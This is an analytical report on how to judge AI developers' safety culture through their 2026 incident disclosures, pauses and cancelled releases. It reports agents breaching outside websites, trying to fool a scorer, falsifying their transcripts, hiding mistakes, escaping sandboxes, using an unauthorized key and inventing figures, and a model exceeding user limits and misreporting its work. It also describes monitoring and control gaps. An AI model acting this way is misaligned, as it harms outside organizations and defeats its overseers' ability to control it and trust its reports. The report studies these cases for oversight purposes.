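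Press accounts give less precise dates for some other cases. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government website, which Axios covered on September 24. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several American government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not consider those interactions breaches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened. Google is not on that list, but its absence doesn't show whether it had no near-misses, failed to notice them or announced them elsewhere.

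### How long the developers took

A developer's candor shows in how soon it publishes a failure after noticing it, since the delay before noticing depends on detection. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI realized that its agents were behind the attack nine days after it started, and said so publicly a day later. In late May, however, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet, seven to eight weeks before the company said anything in public.

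The near-miss was the late-May sighting, about six weeks before the attack. Almost the same interval separated United's near-miss from the crash of Flight 514. United told its own pilots about its near-miss, but at OpenAI, the people who led the security response from July 5, after the agents caused an outage on July 4, did not know about the May sighting or understand its importance. They closed one route, rebuilt the affected server and let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents were communicating again. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led it to act sooner.

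Anthropic announced its breaches 91 to 120 days after the first one, depending on when in April it occurred. For most of that time, Anthropic had not noticed them. Its review almost certainly began no earlier than July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so Anthropic published within two weeks of finding the cases.

OpenAI took longer over the near-misses that nobody outside could have revealed. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of the six reports that OpenAI published on September 16:

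- On August 9, OpenAI discovered that an unreleased model had put unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, 38 days before publication.
- On July 9, it discovered that models had written themselves instructions to hide mistakes or misbehavior from users, 69 days before publication.
- On May 25, it discovered that a model had used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it failed to find, 114 days before publication.

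In another case, in October 2025, a model that could not find a source to cite uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. This seems to be one of the cases that OpenAI discovered on May 25, 2026. If so, the company took about seven months to notice it and nearly four more to publish it.

When outsiders were affected, the developers published within about two weeks of working out what had happened, but when nobody else knew, OpenAI took five to sixteen weeks. Some of that difference is reasonable. A company whose systems have been broken into needs to know at once so it can protect itself, while no outsider urgently needs to hear about a falsified summary in a training run. OpenAI had also meant to collect several cases and publish them together. Still, another developer running a similar experiment could have used the warning in May, as TWA could have used United's.

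### Applying the five questions

OpenAI's July 20 account of its internal model makes a useful contrast with its handling of the wiki, because the same company did both within a few months.

No American law or EU rule required OpenAI to publish its July 20 disclosure, and no outsider had described the behavior. The timing is a little awkward, because OpenAI published it on the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It may have finished writing earlier, or it may have wanted to seem candid before worse news arrived. OpenAI went without the model for a time while it built safeguards, but it may also have benefited from the disclosure, because describing a model as hard to control also makes it sound powerful. Mowshowitz, who praised the disclosure in thezvi as very candid, writes that OpenAI didn't post it from its official account for fear that people would take it for hype.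 OpenAI has since disclosed more near-misses, but outsiders can check very little of what it wrote about this one.

In the wiki case, by contrast, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on Friday, September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and they reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. Because OpenAI did not control this evidence, outsiders could check the case better than almost any other. By then, OpenAI had little to lose by acknowledging the episode. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly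 disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story.

OpenAI officials had known about the wiki but chosen not to disclose it. They later explained that it was not a security incident and that it resembled behavior the company had already reported. The first reason has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the EU code's categories neatly. But the calculative company handled the drifting gauge the same way. The second reason is weaker. If a hundred pilots report the same confusing chart, NASA learns from the later reports that the chart is still confusing people.

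It is unclear whether OpenAI told the authorities before outsiders found the posts. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI filed the report in the spring, it had told the authorities but not the public, and an assessor should judge it less harshly. If it filed in September, an assessor should give it no more credit than for the acknowledgment alone.

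With the invented probabilities used earlier, the July 20 account has a likelihood ratio of 2. Acknowledging the wiki a day after exposure has a ratio close to 1, because nearly any company would have done it. The silence before that is evidence against a proactive culture at OpenAI, but its strength depends on how often a proactive developer would have judged the posts too trivial to publish. An assessor who looked at only one of these cases would misjudge the company.

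It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's review shows a proactive culture. Like the proactive gas company that checked its other gauges, Anthropic looked for the same kind of fault in its own tests after a failure at another company. But Hugging Face had drawn public attention to every developer's test environments, and the three organizations might have traced the breaches themselves. A calculative developer with a competent legal department could well have ordered the same review. The review would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had done it in June.

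### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, announced on September 16, is an attempt to make disclosure decisions routine. It covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, usually those that involve other companies, take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details of any report. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the case to senior leadership.

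Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that a case need not have caused harm or belong to a wider pattern to qualify. That goes well beyond what the state laws require and would have covered the wiki. The deadlines are also ambitious. Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, and the fastest of the six reports with a known discovery date took more than five weeks. An assessor should find out when the countdown starts, though, because a target that runs from the decision to publish does not include the time taken to decide.

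Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was taking this step "voluntarily", as there was no industry-wide standard. No law required it, but OpenAI promised the framework the day after the Nightingale Collective's report. Because it was a response to outside exposure, it doesn't meet the stricter definition of a voluntary safety act. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that broader laws would last longer.

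The framework also makes later reports weaker evidence of a proactive culture. In early October, Mowshowitz noted further misalignment reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's new reports show that it kept reporting after the first batch, but a calculative developer would also follow its own published procedure. Future reports will be stronger evidence if they embarrass OpenAI, arrive before the deadline or fall outside the framework's scope.

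### What METR and Redwood added

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face breach. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had invited them to investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

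Wijk and colleagues counted the agents in what OpenAI had called a "swarm". Roughly 1,200 exchanged messages without authorization, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI named agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while the reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool it. OpenAI's own account contains much of the same evidence, including that most of the agents already had the answer they were supposed to find. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would stop a model from copying them but would do little to stop it from trying to deceive the scorer.

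The reviewers' most troubling finding is that agents did extensive research on how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated, agents had succeeded in doing so in places. All the falsification the reviewers saw was on a small scale, but developers rely on these transcripts to find near-misses, so an agent that can alter its transcript could hide one.

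The review was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information apart from a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also write that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their findings. Because of the volume of material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

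The bigger limitation for anyone judging safety culture is the review's scope. The reviewers did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. They can tell outsiders how the agents behaved, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why a warning from late May failed to reach the people who needed it in July. After an air crash, by comparison, the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself which of the airline's decisions to examine.

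OpenAI deserves some credit for its account of those failures because the account is embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. OpenAI also admitted that it had monitors capable of catching the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face, but did not run them on these tests. A calculative company would be more inclined to blame a previously unknown software flaw, and OpenAI could have done so, since the agents exploited several. The credit should be limited, though, because much of this might have come out anyway. By early September, according to The Next Web, 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating.

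Hudson's test is whether a report surprises managers, and the breach clearly did, since OpenAI's remedies took money and time. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and it temporarily held back its largest planned training run. It is harder to tell whether a near-miss, which has no victim, can now surprise managers too.

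METR has since asked developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

### System cards and the tens of thousands of incidents

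Developers also disclose near-misses in system cards, which they publish with new models to describe how the models behaved in testing. METR searched public documents for incidents that a developer had described in enough detail to assess, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It found 21 incidents in recent Anthropic system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Of the 21, 13 came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

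Anthropic's count is seven times OpenAI's, more likely because Anthropic wrote more of its cases down than because its models misbehave seven times as often. The list doesn't rule out that its models are also worse. METR warns that there may be even more serious incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Ranking developers by published incidents would penalize developers for publishing, a problem aviation avoids by removing names from its reports.

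A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a near-miss from early in training may not be disclosed for months, and a near-miss involving a model that is never released may not appear in any system card. A separate reporting channel can cover unreleased models, and OpenAI's September reports included one.

In late September, news outlets began reporting a far larger number. According to a Mother Jones headline, AI companies said they were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and Asianet Newsable reported the same figure. Both took it from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story of September 26. Mills attributes the figure to unnamed sources, not to the companies. An OpenAI spokesperson talked to her about the company's pause in training, but she quotes no one from OpenAI or Anthropic confirming the total. No published dataset or company document supports the number.

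According to Mills's sources, the total also combines real-world events with events in internal testing, and successful attempts with failed ones. It includes some tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the events are not known to have caused harm, and many are neither incidents nor near-misses by the definitions used here. For example, if a test is built to tempt a model to escape and the model tries and fails, the test has worked roughly as intended.

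Mills gives one figure that can be traced to a document. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but these were adversarial tests in which the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take more than 1.3 million runs. According to her sources, developers do carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so large totals are not surprising. But the 1.5% rate can't be applied to all of a developer's runs, because most of them give a model no such reason to escape.

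The companies began looking this hard for trouble after the Hugging Face breach, and the reactive stage of Hudson's ladder also features a burst of activity after an accident, so a large investigation doesn't by itself show a proactive culture. Mills's sources say some people at OpenAI regard the breach as a one-off because the company has improved its controls and the test involved an unreleased model under unusual conditions. They may be right about the severity. Other executives and researchers told Mills they doubt companies can prevent every kind of misbehavior, an attitude closer to the chronic unease that Hudson recommends.

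Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that disclosure has been slower than the company would have liked because it has to search an enormous volume of agents' logs and work with the organizations affected. A total count of near-misses would be useful to outsiders only if the developer also published the number of runs, the share that came from adversarial tests, the monitors it used and a breakdown by severity. The developer would also have to keep the same monitors long enough to compare quarters, or rerun new monitors on old logs.

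## Delays and pauses that no threshold required

A developer that holds back a model that is ready to sell can lose revenue, customers and research time, whereas publishing a near-miss causes it some embarrassment. Accepting such losses when nothing forced the delay is therefore strong evidence of a proactive culture. But developers also postpone products for ordinary business reasons, and attributing those delays to caution makes them look better.

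### When a delay is informative

In simplified form, a developer will postpone a launch if

$$\text{harm avoided} + \text{reputation gained} + \text{legal trouble avoided} > \text{cost of delay}$$

where each term is the value that the developer itself puts on it. A calculative developer gives little weight to harm that no rule covers, so for that company the first term is close to zero.

Suppose a month's delay costs $50 million, earns goodwill worth $10 million and avoids $15 million in expected legal costs. A calculative developer launches, because the $25 million it would gain by waiting is less than the cost of the delay. A proactive developer that also values the avoided harm at $40 million would gain $65 million, so it waits, and the delay distinguishes the two. If a lawsuit then raises the expected legal costs to $45 million, the calculative developer would gain $55 million by waiting,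 so both delay. Both would also delay if the legal costs stayed at $15 million but waiting cost only $20 million. A delay therefore distinguishes the two only if it costs more than everything the developer gains from waiting apart from safety.

An assessor has at least five rival explanations to consider.

| Rival explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute shortage | The developer also rations its existing products, or launches when new hardware arrives | The computing power goes to safety tests or stands idle |
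| Poor product quality | The model is no better than its predecessor at what customers pay for | Testers preferred the new model and the developer still held it back |
| Legal exposure | The delay follows a lawsuit and covers only what is in dispute | The decision came before the legal threat or went well beyond it |
| Government order | Officials set the terms and the end date | Officials learned of the delay from the developer |
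| Publicity | The announcement comes with requests to lawmakers, and the delay ends when attention fades | The developer kept quiet, or the delay outlasted the coverage |

Much of this evidence is in internal emails and test results, but outsiders can often find out when the developer had planned to launch and what else it released while it waited. If there was no planned date, nobody can say how long the delay was.

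Earlier cases show why a developer's other releases matter when judging a delay. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 for fear of misuse and released it that November. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023, but during that period it launched ChatGPT with an older model and gained millions of users. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back until March 2023, partly to avoid speeding up competition. Anthropic's delay looks more expensive than OpenAI's, because ChatGPT took the market in the meantime. No developer had a safety framework then, so no threshold could have required these delays.

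In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model. Sam Altman attributed the first delay to a research advance and the second to further safety tests, since nobody can recall weights once they are published. Only the second delay is evidence about safety culture. OpenAI released the model that August.

### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held something back four times between July and September 2026, for different reasons.

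| What OpenAI held back | Prompt | Did its framework demand this? | How long | Released during the delay or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on GPT-6 Astra without stricter security | A framework threshold | Largely | From August 7; much of it still paused on August 18 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach, and the Astra finding | In part | Two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | GPT-6 Astra |
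| Tool use by its most capable models | An agent that reached the internet on September 20 | No threshold named | 11 days by OpenAI's count | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own judgment | Unclear | Canceled | GPT-6.1 Sol, a day later |

In the first case, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and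 let the rest continue.

The framework then in force dated from April 2025. At the Critical level, it calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The restrictions were therefore mostly compliance with the framework and SB 53, so they are weak evidence of a proactive safety culture, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

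OpenAI deserves a little more credit than that for the timing. It acted while the result was uncertain, 25 days before it formally designated Astra as Critical, and a company looking for reasons to continue could have spent those weeks on more tests. The framework's condition for continuing is also worded fairly leniently, because a developer can specify safeguards long before they work. OpenAI published a list of new controls on the same day as the warning, and could have argued that the list met the condition.

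The government doesn't seem to have ordered the slowdown. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The length of the delay is unclear. Twenty-seven days passed between the warning and the release of Astra on September 3, but OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so it may have already planned to take some or all of that time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states only that the company delayed "parts of Astra's development and release".

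OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these restrictions, OpenAI gave up some sales to security professionals, who were likely to find the model overcautious, but the framework required strong safeguards at the Critical level anyway.

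By late October, releasing a model at the Critical level had become routine. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the threshold, to developers and all paying ChatGPT users, and reused the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents the release as an extension of the earlier one. A future developer that slows down at the Critical level will be following an established procedure, so the delay will reveal little about its safety culture, though a delay at the next unfamiliar threshold might again reveal something.

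### Pauses after an incident

On August 18, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) begins by giving the breach and the Astra finding as the two reasons for urgency, and in its September post, OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the breach.

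One objection is that Hudson's reactive companies also stop after an accident. Almost any developer whose agents had just broken into another company would stop something, if only for legal reasons. On this view, the pause was a response to the accident and is not evidence of a proactive culture.

The objection is right about the decision to stop, but the developer also has to decide how much to pause and what to change before it restarts. A reactive company repairs the fault that caused the accident and carries on, as OpenAI did with its short-lived fix in early July. A proactive company takes the accident as evidence of other faults it hasn't found, and looks for them in parts of its work where nothing has gone wrong yet.

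By that standard, the August pause went well beyond the accident, and no threshold required all the steps OpenAI took. The breach began in a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI also stopped training runs and applied its new monitoring rule to training as well as tests. It began to require stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and wrote that its approach needed to extend "beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

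OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders can't check this claim, and every company in OpenAI's position would be tempted to make it. OpenAI also gave a more useful estimate, that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the company keeps its monitors, and a later cut would be a sign that monitoring had become a lower priority.

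OpenAI's new network controls weren't sufficient. In August, OpenAI said they were designed so that one compromised workload could not reach the internet by itself. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI admitted its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Monitoring caught the agent quickly, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that it ran for about two and a half hours. That is longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm after its most serious alerts. An assessor should find out whether this was that kind of alert.

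OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models that involved tools. This response is better evidence than the one in August, because the trigger was much smaller. The agent had done little obvious harm, and fixing the filter would have dealt with the immediate fault. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, although the training rewards had correctly penalized its behavior and a calculative company could have resumed training on that basis.

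During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported the software flaws to the software's maintainers. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so outsiders benefited too. OpenAI was looking for faults that no incident had yet exposed, which is the behavior that distinguishes the proactive stage, though it began the search only after two incidents.

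The timing is less flattering. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI decided to halt development just hours after disclosing, on Friday, September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's count of 11 days runs from September 20, when it had stopped only one run, to October 1. If it decided on the wider pause on September 25, that pause lasted six days. The pause also didn't interrupt product releases, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol before it ended. It delayed research, but a week is short enough for a company to make up.

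Publicity is therefore a reasonable rival explanation, at least in part. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, an issue of its public-affairs newsletter, also promoted a roughly eight-gigawatt AI infrastructure project in Ohio and called for changes to SB 53. One change would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI had already started paying for such monitoring, so the change would make its competitors pay for it too. It would probably also make those competitors safer, and OpenAI could want the change for both reasons.

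OpenAI alone decided when to resume training. METR and Redwood Research announced on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer that let an outside body decide whether its conditions for restarting were met would give much stronger evidence of a proactive safety culture, because it could not end the pause whenever it became uncomfortable.

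Similarly, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It halted the evaluations in direct response to its models' breaches of three organizations. This also had a drawback for safety, since outside evaluators could learn less about the models in the meantime. Pausing training environments went further, because the breaches had occurred in tests rather than training. Anthropic was no longer bound by its pledge to pause, which it had dropped in February. It kept releasing products, however, and launched Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

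### Restricted and suspended models at Anthropic and Meta

In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. An assessor should compare that decision with version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force. If the policy would have allowed a general release, the restriction was Anthropic's own choice and deserves real weight as evidence of a proactive safety culture. But a large model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. That explanation would look weaker if Anthropic had turned away buyers it had the capacity to serve. The restricted release also brought Anthropic customers and goodwill.

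A government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, so the suspension is hardly evidence about Anthropic's culture, since both a proactive and a calculative company would obey. An assessor can learn something only from what Anthropic did beyond the order, for example if it had already begun to withdraw the model, or kept it offline after the government allowed its return. Resistance to the order would also be ambiguous, since a company may sincerely believe officials have misjudged a risk.

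Meta's delay of a Muse model is the hardest to assess. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He had a reason to draw attention to the delay, because it supported his case that companies can restrain themselves. The safety concerns may still have been real, and test results and the planned launch date would help to confirm them. An assessor should give little credit until Meta shows what it found and what it changed.

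### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is the closest example of a voluntary, costly delay. The Wall Street Journal reported it on September 28, and most other accounts rely on that story. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was meant to handle more complicated tasks with less human help, and in tests it got better at finishing them.

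GPT-6.1 Astra also got worse at staying within the limits users set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model would continue with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify.

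Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also described a trade-off in OpenAI's efforts to fix what it calls "model laziness", in which a model gives up before a task is done. A model trained to push through obstacles may also push through those that people put there on purpose.

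No capability threshold seems to have required the cancellation. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deception appear in the section on alignment, not the one on the Preparedness Framework. In the published quotations, Jain referred to a standard for releasing models to users and did not mention the framework.

The framework may still have had some influence. When OpenAI designated the first Astra as Critical, it said its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorized actions on its own. It wrote that models with such cyber abilities need a very high standard of alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably also at the Critical level, since it was an upgrade of a Critical model. If so, a tendency to exceed its authority counted against its safeguards under the framework, and OpenAI might have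 had to improve those safeguards before releasing the model. An assessor with access to the company could check whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the release or executives canceled it first.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than it first appeared. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol a day after the news broke. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised the model as nearly matching the first GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, $2 instead of $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Customers who would have bought GPT-6.1 Astra could buy Sol or the existing Astra instead, so OpenAI lost only the sales that neither model could replace.

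Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned $100 million a month, and OpenAI still receives $80 million of that from customers who use its other models instead. The cancellation then costs OpenAI $20 million a month. The share of revenue it actually keeps is unknown. That share would be smaller if many customers had chosen the cheaper Sol, or if those with the hardest tasks had gone to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The first Astra still led Sol on difficult scientific work, so there was presumably some demand for an even stronger model.

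OpenAI also kept much of its investment. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and reward the correct behavior in further training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared on November 17. If OpenAI released the model that day, the cancellation was more like a postponement, because customers got an upgraded Astra 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended date in October.

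Poor product quality is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from safety. Businesses don't want software that contacts outside services without permission and then misreports what it did, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing tasks, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The explanation would be much weaker if OpenAI's trial customers had wanted the model despite its faults.

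OpenAI faced considerable legal risk. Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, and several of its earlier incidents were under investigation. Releasing a model that its own tests had found more deceptive would have given its opponents useful evidence. Publicity may have been another motive, because OpenAI had joined calls for slower development that month and Jain gave the Journal an interview. But canceling a flagship model the day before the company's developer conference is a poor way to seek good press. Altman had already ruled out an IPO in 2026, which removed one reason to hurry.

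There is little public evidence of a compute shortage, but the September pause may have contributed to the cancellation. When OpenAI canceled the model, it had stopped training its most capable models with tools, and correcting the faults would have required that kind of training. The pause may have made it impossible to fix the model before the October launch. If so, the cancellation and the pause share a cause, and an assessor shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

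Sol's test results also cast doubt on how firm OpenAI's standard is. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports how often models tried to get around a warning in tests: 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol, 23.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17.4% for the first GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol about a week before it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. A less capable model can do less damage, so a stricter standard for Astra is defensible. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether it failed a fixed standard or was simply worse than the model it was meant to replace.

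The cancellation is still moderate evidence of a proactive culture. If a proactive developer would have canceled the model in these circumstances with probability 0.6 and a calculative one with probability 0.4 (both figures are invented), an assessor's estimate that OpenAI's culture is proactive rises from 20% to 27%. If OpenAI had faced no lawsuits and had no substitute to sell, both kinds of developer would have found it harder to cancel, especially the calculative one. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the estimate would have risen to 56%. OpenAI could strengthen the case by publishing the results of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the two evaluations side by side, so that outsiders could see how large the fault was and whether the extra weeks had repaired it.

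## Safety work outside the framework's scope

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests that no threshold in its framework seems to have required. A developer that does only what its framework requires has little reason to run such tests, so work on risks outside the framework can help distinguish a proactive developer from a calculative one. Some of this work can also be measured, for example by papers published, money granted and engineers reassigned. Developers supply most of these numbers themselves, usually without the totals needed to interpret them.

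### What the frameworks cover and leave out

METR listed the dangers each framework covered in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts review nine developers, records what had changed by early June 2026.

| Developer | Dangers covered in December 2025 | Changes by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI that does AI research | Added sabotage and loss of control in a separate compliance framework |
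| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | None to the Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that does AI research; misalignment | Moved AI research into the misalignment section, next to stealth and situational awareness |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Added loss of control |

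In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which the company says applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). An assessor therefore shouldn't count the new framework as work beyond those requirements. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's criteria for including a danger explain many of the gaps. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions can harm that person irreversibly, but flattery is hardly novel and its effects are difficult to measure. The American state laws have a similar gap, because they count only harm from a single incident, and a chatbot harms its users one at a time.

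Families have sued OpenAI and Google over these omitted harms, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel called developers' narrow focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The institute also lists psychosis, the erosion of users' independent thinking and effects on education among the harms that standard tests miss.

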